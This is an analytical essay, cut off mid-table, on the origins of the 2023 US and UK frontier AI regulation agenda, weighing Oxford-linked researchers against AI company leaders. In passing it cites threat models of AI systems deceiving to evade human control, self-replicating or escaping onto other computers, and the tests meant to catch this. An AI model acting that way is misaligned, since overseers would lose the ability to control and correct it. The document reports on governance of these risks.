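# Who Caused the 2023 Frontier AI Regulation Agenda: The Competing Claims and the Evidence

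## What the 2023 agenda was and what it means to have caused it

The 2023 frontier AI regulation agenda was a set of proposals for governing the most capable artificial intelligence models, which the United States and British governments took up that year. It had six parts: a definition of the models covered, tests for dangerous capabilities, a duty to report to or register with the government, licensing, thresholds set by computing power, and state bodies to do the testing. By the end of December 2023, President Biden had put several of these into an executive order and companies had made voluntary promises about testing, but licensing remained a proposal.

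Observers disagree about where the agenda came from. Some trace it to a small group of researchers linked to Oxford University, others to the heads of AI companies, to Congress or to national-security experts. They disagree partly about facts, such as who advised whom and when, and partly because they use the word "caused" to mean different things.

### The six parts and how far each one got

| Part | What it asks for | Position at the end of 2023 |
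|---|---|---|
| Definition of frontier models | A line between the most capable general-purpose models and the rest | Legal definition in the US order; looser ones in the company pledges and at the British summit |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests of whether a model can do serious harm, such as help to make a biological weapon | Voluntary pledge; US guidelines on the way |
| Reporting or registration | Developers tell government about training, security and test results | Ordered in the US, with the deadline in January 2024 |
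| Licensing | Government permission before a company develops or releases certain models | Proposal only |
| Compute thresholds | An amount of training computation above which duties apply | Interim figures in the US order |
| State testing bodies | A public institute that examines models | British institute set up without regulatory powers; American one announced |

The definitions of "frontier" covered different sets of models. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues 2023) applied the word to foundation models (models trained on broad data that can serve many purposes) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" lets duties apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The British government's definition for its AI Safety Summit that November covered any general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the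 most advanced ones of the day, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The American company pledges covered only models more powerful than any yet released.

Those pledges came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces them. In the full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their systems, which means deliberately trying to find flaws. The testers were to give special attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattack, the control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies intended the promises to last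 until regulation on the same matters came into force, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further. Most of it had little to do with frontier models and dealt with matters such as workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The frontier agenda is mainly in section 4, and section 3 defines the models it covers, which the order calls "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), AGORA's copy of the order, defines such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling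 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

In Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. The Secretary was to do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company had to report its training activities and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

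The Secretary had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty on companies. So at the end of 2023 the instruction to the Secretary was binding, but the deadline had not yet passed.

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters the rule would cover, and set interim thresholds. The rule covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It covered a cluster based on a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum speed for the network connecting its machines. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order's model threshold the first living example of a compute threshold and puts 10^26 at roughly five times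 the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on 9 December 2023 and which became law the following year, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations.

The order's provisions on testing mostly assigned work to federal agencies. NIST was to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days, and the Department of Energy was to build tools for judging whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. The Department of Homeland Security was to recommend rules for models relevant to such weapons. Section 4.2 required a company to inform the government, but did not require it to get permission or pass a test before releasing a model.

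The 2023 agenda had only limited legal force. An executive order binds federal agencies and can draw on powers Congress has already granted, but a later president can cancel it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and, in a further order (Federal Register, 2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament passed a statute on frontier models in 2023.

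Britain's contribution was a new institution, the AI Safety Institute. It began as the government's Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a discussion that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, helped to organise. The institute examines and tests new models, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. A committee of MPs had asked in August for an AI bill in the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws, but the speech made only a minor reference to AI. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the week of the summit. *AI governance on a global stage* (Lang, 2023) reports that its task was to develop standards for measurement and evaluation.

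Licensing is the remaining part of the agenda. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year. Congress did not enact a licensing regime. Licensing was the most intrusive of the six parts and the only one that neither government adopted in any form.

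### The four candidates

The first candidate is a group of researchers linked to Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, including advanced AI, until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI in 2018, became independent in 2021, and works on how governments and companies should handle AI. How much influence the group can claim depends on who counts as a member. A narrow definition includes only people at FHI or GovAI in 2023, a wider one adds former staff, and the widest adds people who shared their funders, fellowships or close collaborators. A wider definition makes it easier to find an "Oxford-linked" person near any given decision, but that person's presence is then weaker evidence of the group's influence.

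The leaders of AI companies are another candidate, since several publicly asked for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for it before a Senate subcommittee in May, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models" in July (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, 2023). Members of Congress held hearings and wrote frameworks, and may have arrived at licensing and reporting from their own experience of regulating other industries. National-security experts became interested in the same models through their concern with weapons, cyberattacks and the export of advanced chips. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, argued for guardrails on distributing any model that someone could use to threaten national security (CNAS, 2023).

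These groups overlap. Fist is a listed author of the July paper, its first author held positions at both GovAI and CNAS, and several other authors worked at OpenAI. An idea that passed through these people could count as evidence for three of the four candidates at once.

### Five kinds of credit

The rule that a developer must report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations illustrates three kinds of credit. The first goes to whoever first suggested that governments could use training computation to pick out the models worth watching. The second goes to whoever, perhaps someone else and years later, made the idea usable by specifying a unit, a threshold, a list of things to report and a statute under which to demand them. The third goes to whoever brought the proposal into an office where people could act on it, either by taking a job there or by briefing those who had one.

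The rule also depended on timing. Officials had little reason to spend time on it while few people outside the field were thinking about large AI models. Lang dates the change to the public release of ChatGPT, almost a year before the order. The people who built and released ChatGPT did more than any policy paper to create that opportunity, whether or not they wanted a reporting rule. The last step was the decision to adopt the rule, which Biden made by signing the order.

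Two people can agree on every step of such a history and still disagree about who caused the rule, if one credits the inventor of the idea and the other credits the president. How much the middle steps matter is a more substantive question. One view is that officials in a hurry use whatever workable draft is available, so the people who prepared it shape the result. Another is that a government that wants a rule badly enough can usually find someone to write one. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how many workable drafts there were in 2023 and how much they differed.

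### Contributing and necessary causes

A contributing cause plays a part in how something came about, while a necessary cause is one without which it would not have happened. If three friends push a stalled car to the top of a slope, and any two of them would have got it there, then each friend is a contributing cause but none is a necessary one.

It is fairly easy to show that somebody contributed to the agenda, given evidence that their work entered the process and made some difference there. Showing that they were necessary also requires a judgement about what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe.

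The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. An adviser who proposed the figure of 10^26 might have been necessary for that figure but not for a reporting rule, which could have used another number. Timing matters in the same way, since without a given group a government might have done much the same thing eighteen months later.

The answer may also differ for each part of the agenda. Compute thresholds are a technical device that few people outside AI policy would have thought of. Governments have long used licensing for medicines and aircraft, so a senator could think of it without a specialist's help. There was also no decision to adopt licensing, so one can ask only who brought it into the debate.

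### Process tracing and its two main tests

Political scientists use process tracing to judge what caused a one-off event. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. In practice, the investigator works out what evidence each rival explanation should have left, then looks for it.

The hoop test checks for evidence that a claim needs in order to survive. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing does not prove it. Collier takes his illustrations from "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is found dead. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curry, and only a member of the trainer's household could have put it there. The obvious suspect, a stranger named Simpson, is ruled out because he had no access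 to the dish. For the 2023 agenda, anyone who claims that a paper shaped a rule must show that the drafters could have seen the paper, or an early version of it, before they settled the text.

Evidence passes the smoking-gun test if it would be surprising unless the claim were true. The curry also passes this test, because opium in a dish that only the household could reach is very hard to explain unless the plot began in the household. A White House drafting note that took the 10^26 figure from a named memo would likewise be smoking-gun evidence of the memo author's influence. Failing to find such a note would prove little, since governments seldom publish their working papers.

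Collier's 2019 addendum points to later work that replaces these yes-or-no tests with degrees of probability. That work rests on Bayes's rule, under which the odds on a claim after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a claim starts with a probability of 50 per cent. A hoop-like piece of evidence has a 95 per cent chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. Finding it raises the claim's probability to about 66 per cent, while its absence lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. A smoking gun might have only a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the claim is true, but a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Finding it raises the probability to about 95 per cent, while its absence lowers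 the probability only to about 45 per cent.

Hoops also vary in size. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that passing a hoop test counts for more when the required condition is rare. That an adviser had met White House staff is a wide hoop, because in a field as small as AI policy a great many people had. (The "necessary" of a hoop test, incidentally, has nothing to do with necessary causes. The evidence is necessary for the claim to stand, even where the claim is only that somebody contributed.)

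Much evidence falls short of either test, and which test a piece of evidence belongs to can depend on background knowledge. The dead trainer in "Silver Blaze" was carrying a surgical knife. Collier notes that the knife confirms he meant to harm the horse if it was exceptionally odd for him to have one, but is only a hint, a "straw in the wind", if it was somewhat odd. Similarly, the value of a phrase as evidence when it appears in both a research paper and a government order depends on how many other people were already using it.

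A policy agenda can have more than one cause. The same addendum adopts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations do not always exclude each other, since two may operate side by side or one may contain the other. Strong evidence that GovAI researchers supplied the form of the reporting rule would therefore not weaken a claim that company leaders created the demand for it, nor would it show where the senators' licensing plan came from.

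## The case for Oxford-linked researchers as the main source

Governments that wanted rules for advanced AI in 2023 needed others to propose them, but few people had worked on the question. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* that policymakers had woken up to the technology "quite abruptly", while "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". The case for Oxford is that its researchers already had proposals. If so, there should be FHI or GovAI texts that set out the parts of the agenda before governments asked for them, and some route by which those texts could have reached decision-makers.

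### From *Superintelligence* to compute governance

The oldest text in the case is *Superintelligence* (2014), which Nick Bostrom wrote at FHI. He discussed how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. His proposed safeguards included "tripwires", mechanisms that run diagnostic tests on a system and shut it down if they find signs of dangerous activity. Dangerous-capability evaluations also test a system for danger before people rely on it. But developers build tripwires into a machine, whereas the 2023 agenda concerned companies' obligations to governments. The book contains nothing like a reporting rule with a compute threshold. It probably influenced the agenda indirectly, through the people it drew into the subject.

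Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is closer to policy. Dafoe, who directed GovAI while it was part of FHI, sorted the field into questions about the technology, the politics around it and the institutions that would govern it well. Officials could not have enacted these research questions, but FHI was organising work on how to govern advanced AI more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

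Later work was more practical. Toby Shevlane's GovAI essay *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022) described "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy. The developer can then see how people use the model and block some uses, which is very hard once anyone can download it.

Other GovAI researchers were working on compute governance, the use of computing power as a means of overseeing AI development. Heim and Anderljung (2022) combined the two approaches in *Future of Compute Review*, which they sent to a British government review of the country's computing needs on 5 August 2022, almost four months before the release of ChatGPT. They argued that training compute is a rough guide to how much care a model needs, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and models that perform better can do more good and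 more harm. The quality of the training data matters too, but nobody had agreed on a way to measure it.

They recommended that if Britain set up a public fund of computing power for researchers, projects that received more compute should face more review. They had suggested the same to an American task force a few weeks earlier. They also expected training compute to become "a particularly important factor" in the regulatory burdens on future systems. Compute thresholds rest on the same principle, which both governments had received in writing before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

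The submission still fell short of the 2023 agenda, since its five recommendations did not include a duty to report training runs or a licensing requirement. Heim and Anderljung also expected regulatory burdens to grow with a model's capabilities "in coming decades", so they do not seem to have thought a rule was imminent. GovAI researchers left out the reference to decades when they reused the passage in a July 2023 submission to the White House.

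Anderljung (2022) wrote in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* that the new team would spend some time on advice and advocacy but would "lean heavily on other actors" for that work.

The reporting duty seems to have come from a different group. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) was a response to the same British call for evidence. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Two of her co-authors were at Cambridge and two at the AI company Anthropic, and none gave an Oxford affiliation. When GovAI researchers later supported a duty to report large training runs, they referred readers to this submission for the details, not to their own. Oxford therefore has no clear claim to have invented the reporting rule under the narrow definition. It does have one under the widest definition, which includes close collaborators,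 but so do Cambridge and Anthropic.

### The spring of 2023

The review's final report, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, came out in March 2023 and said little about the risks of AI. Whittlestone and Avin then wrote *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023) with Heim and Anderljung of GovAI and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They asked the government to explore requiring AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps one day to apply for a licence for them. A voluntary pilot could come first. They also wanted companies that sell computing power to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks check theirs.

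They argued for focusing on compute because AI hardware is concentrated in a few places, easy to count and hard to duplicate, so a government can monitor the riskiest projects and leave everyone else alone.

This four-page reply is the best evidence that people at GovAI had combined the reporting rule, the threshold and the licence early in 2023. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin's institute at Cambridge, announced it as a joint publication by the authors' four organisations, including OpenAI. But Whittlestone and colleagues described the views as their own on GovAI's website.

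In May, GovAI published a survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The researchers put 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do to experts from industry, universities and civil society, and 51 people responded. Anderljung and colleagues give the main figures, which combine those who somewhat agreed with those who strongly agreed:

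| What AI companies should do | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release | 98% |
| Have outsiders audit and red-team their models | 98% |
| Keep testing for dangerous capabilities after release | 97% |
| Assess risks before training | 94% |
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 93% |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 84% |

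With a sample this small, 98 per cent means everyone but one person. GovAI also chose whom to ask, and the statements concerned what companies should do. Someone can think a company ought to test its models without wanting a law that requires it. If nearly every specialist already favoured such tests, an official could have heard about them from almost any specialist, not only from one linked to Oxford.

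*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, came out later the same month and proposed testing whether a model can cause serious harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to do so. GovAI lists the paper among its outputs, but Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind by then, so the company has at least as good a claim to it.

### What the July paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues combined these ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023. They started from three difficulties: a model can acquire unexpected dangerous abilities, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to it, and copies can spread quickly through theft or open release. Rules that apply only once a model is on the market may therefore come too late, so they wanted rules that also covered development.

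They proposed that governments bring together companies, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives to write and update safety standards. Until better standards existed, they suggested that developers assess each model's risks, have outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and watch for new dangers afterwards. Under their proposal, a developer that could not reduce a model's severe risks would not release it.

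Regulators would also need to know what developers were doing. Anderljung and colleagues suggested voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compared compulsory reporting to the financial reports that American law has required of listed companies since 1934.

They considered increasingly severe ways to make companies comply. Voluntary certification would help but would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could publicise violations and impose fines. The most severe measure was to require a licence, as governments already do in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing. A company would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop it, since someone could steal the model before its release and companies often use models internally first. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it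 could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks before training began.

They were cautious about licensing. They wrote that it was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that the burden could be out of proportion to the danger from the models of the day, and that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that held the licences. The paper outlined the beginnings of a licensing scheme but did not recommend introducing it immediately.

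In an appendix on legal definitions, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that a regulator could treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than some amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 operations. Biden's order later used the same number. Such a test is simple and objective, and a developer can apply it before training starts. It also falls on companies that can afford to comply. Its weakness is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so over time more dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. The appendix lists several other approaches and makes no definite recommendation.

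White House staff may have taken the figure from the paper, which came out less than four months before the order. The match is limited evidence of this, because GPT-4 had used roughly a fifth of that much compute, and anyone who wanted a round power of ten just above the largest models of 2023 would probably have chosen 10^26.

Other advisers quickly adopted the paper's reasoning. On 20 July CNAS described much the same three difficulties to policymakers, though Anderljung and Fist, who co-wrote the paper, both had positions there.

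### What GovAI told the White House

On 7 July, the day after the paper came out, four GovAI researchers sent similar proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for views on national AI priorities. They wrote in their own names, not GovAI's. Their submission, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), recommended that frontier developers report training runs above a certain threshold and that sellers of computing power identify their largest customers.

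As a first step, the researchers suggested a voluntary pilot with developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies would share information about their compute use and the results of capability tests, and could give "a state actor" direct access to a model shortly before its release. The researchers also wanted the government to support standards for frontier models, perhaps by adapting NIST's existing guidance on AI risk. They asked for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US chip export controls. They were undecided on licensing because they did not know whether the next generation of models would warrant it.

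The order that Biden signed sixteen weeks later has a similar outline, which helps the Oxford case. It requires reports on training and test results, calls for guidance from NIST, and does not require a licence. But the office had invited comments from the public, so the submission is evidence that the proposals reached the White House, but not that the people drafting the order used them.

### GovAI's own claims

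GovAI claims less influence for itself than the case for Oxford requires. Its annual report described the July paper as "among the earliest and most thorough treatments" of the case for regulating frontier AI, and said that witnesses had cited it in testimony to both the House and the Senate. The Senate witness was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who testified on 25 July 2023. GovAI also wrote that its expert survey had circulated widely among policymakers in Britain and the European Union.

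GovAI's claims about Britain are the most specific. It produced memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy. In the United States, it reported written submissions and meetings in Washington, but it was still hoping to hire one or two policy researchers there in 2024.

GovAI's boldest claim is that Lennart Heim's work on compute governance "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but it did not say which policies. GovAI depends on donations and so has reason to present its influence generously, yet it mentions neither the reporting rule nor the 10^26 figure in any of these claims. But someone who had helped to draft an order in confidence might not advertise it.

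One of GovAI's claims also suggests that an idea passed from the American government to GovAI. GovAI reported that the government was exploring measures discussed in GovAI's papers, including identity checks by sellers of computing power. The document GovAI linked to is from January 2021, when President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose checks on cloud companies' foreign customers as a defence against hackers. GovAI's paper on the subject came out in 2023.

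### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The main difficulty for the Oxford case is timing. Altman and other witnesses discussed licensing at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, seven weeks before the July paper came out, so the published paper cannot have been the source of what they said. It fails the hoop test for the hearing, although it passes for the October order. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), a submission to another US agency, also came too late, on 12 June.

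Other people were already discussing licensing when Anderljung and colleagues wrote about it, as their own citations show. They cited the hearing, quoted a call for a licensing regime from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and mentioned a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

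Here is how the Oxford network's texts on each part of the agenda compare with the date of the hearing:

| Part | Text | Before 16 May 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of frontier models | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | GovAI's expert survey, May 2023 | Yes, by a few days |
| Reporting | Whittlestone and colleagues, after 6 March 2023 | Probably |
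| Licensing | The same reply, as a possibility for the future | Probably |
| Compute thresholds | Heim and Anderljung, August 2022, for the principle; the July paper for 10^26 | Principle yes, figure no |
| State testing bodies | Schuett and colleagues, July 2023, on access for "a state actor" | No |

Oxford's claim is weakest for the testing bodies, because the British government had already announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in April.

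For reporting and licensing, the case depends heavily on when Whittlestone and colleagues wrote their reply. The reply is undated but must be later than the review of 6 March. It mentions ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot as recent advances but not GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, so they probably wrote it in March or soon afterwards. Sastry signed it, so at least one person at Altman's company knew the proposals.

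In their reply, Whittlestone and colleagues supported their proposals by quoting a blog post in which Altman had already written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". The reply therefore cannot have given him the idea, though he could have picked it up from his own staff or from the 2022 submission.

The July paper probably had early drafts too. Its title page mentions a workshop on a draft but gives no date for it. The paper lists 24 authors, only four of them with a GovAI affiliation, and several worked at OpenAI. It seems unlikely that so large a group started after 16 May, held a workshop, revised the text and published it by 6 July. Papers by these researchers could also spend a long time in draft. In July 2023 Schuett and colleagues cited one on computing power and AI governance as forthcoming, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published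 it the following February.

GovAI also had opportunities to pass on ideas in person. Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the British Cabinet Office, advising on how to regulate AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. In early 2023 GovAI ran an eight-week course on AI risks and policy for "current and future US policy practitioners". Neither fact connects GovAI to the hearing, but a list of the course's participants might.

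The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, repeated at least one GovAI proposal in nearly its original words. It recommended an approach in which "access to larger amounts of compute comes with additional requirements". Heim and Anderljung had used almost the same phrase in August 2022, and Whittlestone and colleagues had repeated it. Someone at the institute had very likely read one of these texts. But the proposal was about public computing funds, which were not part of the agenda the two governments took up.

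Nobody has produced comparable evidence for the Senate hearing, such as a draft from before 16 May held by a witness or a senator's staff. Oxford influence on the proposals made there is plausible because many of these people worked together, but it is unproven without such evidence.

Anderljung's description of his own work, in an 80,000 Hours interview released four days after the July paper, fits a more limited role. He credited the previous six months of progress in AI policy mainly to the release of ChatGPT. He said advisers once had to choose among everything a government might conceivably do, but were increasingly looking for "a good version of" something a government already wanted.

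## The case for AI company leaders

If governments in 2023 already wanted some form of AI regulation, as Anderljung suggested, somebody had made them want it, and the heads of the AI companies had the best opportunity to do so. They had built the products that made the subject urgent. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been calling for regulation since before the company existed, and in early May 2023 he discussed AI with the president and vice president.

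### Altman's proposals of 2015

In early 2015 Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs start-ups, wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the second, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued that every government should regulate its development. The technology news site VentureBeat reported on the proposal the same day.

Altman wanted a new agency because he thought the American government had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would look for groups that seemed to be training such a system or getting help from one. Companies working on the technology would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how the systems worked. Past "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of a program's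 self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents.

Some of his other ideas had no counterpart in 2023. He wanted the law to require the first superhuman system to be incapable of harming humanity and to detect rival systems without acting against them. He conceded that nobody knew how to build such a system.

The post still anticipated parts of the 2023 agenda. Altman wanted companies to show a regulator what their systems can do, which is a form of reporting to government. He also proposed a checkpoint that would trigger extra duties, which is a kind of threshold, although he did not explain how to measure it. He mentioned computing power only in a footnote about when such machines might arrive, and he did not mention licences. Heim and Anderljung wrote about training compute and regulation seven years later,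 so Altman asked for capability reporting well before anyone at GovAI worked out a threshold for it.

Altman did not come to the subject alone, however. In his first post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". At the end of the second, he thanked seven people for reading drafts and singled out Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. The others included Holden Karnofsky, who was building the foundation that became Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. None of the seven worked at FHI, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser count as Oxford-linked only under the widest definition.

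Altman's alarm about superhuman AI therefore came partly from an Oxford book. There is less reason to think his remedies did, since many people would suggest inspections, outside review and a new agency for a dangerous industry. The one precedent he named for government control was the classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium.

Altman's emails from the same year suggest that his interest in regulation was real and that he thought about when to express it. In May 2015 he proposed an AI laboratory to Elon Musk and wrote that it would "aggressively support all regulation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which reproduces documents from a later lawsuit between the two men. A month later he suggested holding back a "regulation letter" until the laboratory was under way, when he could release it as the thoughts of someone already doing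 the work. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that Musk agreed to the whole plan. So from the beginning Altman expected to call for regulation as the head of an AI developer.

### What the companies proposed in May 2023

OpenAI returned to the subject on 24 February 2023, in the blog post that Whittlestone and colleagues later quoted. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a collection of company statements from 2023, reproduces other parts of it. OpenAI wanted independent audits before it released new systems. It suggested that outside review might one day be necessary before training began, and that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased their use of computing power. These ideas were public before the British compute review came out in March.

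Altman took a more definite plan to the Senate. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, made three recommendations to the subcommittee on 16 May:

- Companies building the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. The government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability.
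- A broad range of experts and organisations should help to write the standards and update them as the technology changed.
- Policymakers should consider how to apply licensing worldwide, and whether an intergovernmental body should oversee it.

The words "licensing or registration" left open whether a company would need permission or would only have to inform the government. Altman was more definite when a senator asked what he would do if he were in charge for a day. He said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences, set tests that a model must pass before release, and require independent audits. He suggested testing, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

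Others at the hearing, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also had proposals, but Altman's got an unusually warm reception. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described licensing as the centrepiece of the testimony and reported that Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their own licensing regime. This sequence is the best evidence that a company leader advanced the agenda, although Blumenthal may have been thinking about licensing before he invited Altman.

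Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems far more capable than any that existed. They argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate, perhaps through a joint government project or an agreed limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year. They also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. Companies could begin following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them before any international body existed.

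The 2023 agenda followed the first two of these steps fairly closely. The companies made voluntary promises in July, and Biden ordered reports on models above a compute threshold in October. The founders had publicly proposed a compute threshold more than six weeks before the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, though they suggested no figure and had in mind later systems than those the order covered.

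Microsoft also backed licensing that month in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Brad Smith wanted a federal licensing regime and a new agency to regulate powerful AI. Microsoft's support strengthened Altman's proposal but is weaker evidence of where the idea came from, because Microsoft had just committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and worked closely with it.

By June, Thomas Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was writing of a mounting "drum beat" of company chiefs asking for government regulation. *Three challenges AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) also quoted Altman's call for a licensing agency.

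### Testing, the July pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

The companies have a stronger claim to credit for dangerous-capability evaluation, because they had begun doing it. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The company had asked outside experts to look for problems, including information that could help people make weapons. It had arranged for the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, to test whether the model could carry out certain tasks autonomously. When GovAI asked experts whether companies should test for dangerous capabilities before release, OpenAI had already done so with GPT-4. But it had relied on outsiders for the autonomy test, so OpenAI shares the credit with the people who designed that test.

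In the July pledges, the companies publicly promised to follow this practice. The dangers listed in the pledges overlap with those covered by the tests in Biden's order three months later, so the pledges are a plausible source for the order's list. But the White House had organised the pledges, and its staff may have written both lists, which weakens the overlap as evidence of the companies' influence.

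Altman saw voluntary promises as a step toward law. In written answers to senators after the May hearing, he said companies could make commitments on testing "even before new laws are fully implemented". He also supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the same subcommittee on 25 July that legislation could go further than the pledges Anthropic had just made. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and warned that this might slow AI development substantially.

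The next day Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would share safety research and good practice and work with governments. It came too late to influence the Senate hearing in May or the first drafts of the pledges, but it let the companies speak jointly before Biden's order and the British summit. That same month Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, wrote that critics would almost immediately accuse an industry-funded auditing group of capture, and that the group might be tempted to go easy on its members. He thought a government agency that audited every model above set thresholds would be more robust.

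### What the companies disagreed about

The AI companies below all accepted some government role, but they disagreed about what the government should do and who should do it.

| Company | Main request in 2023 | Proposed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences or registration for the most capable future models, with tests and audits | A new agency |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models | A new agency |
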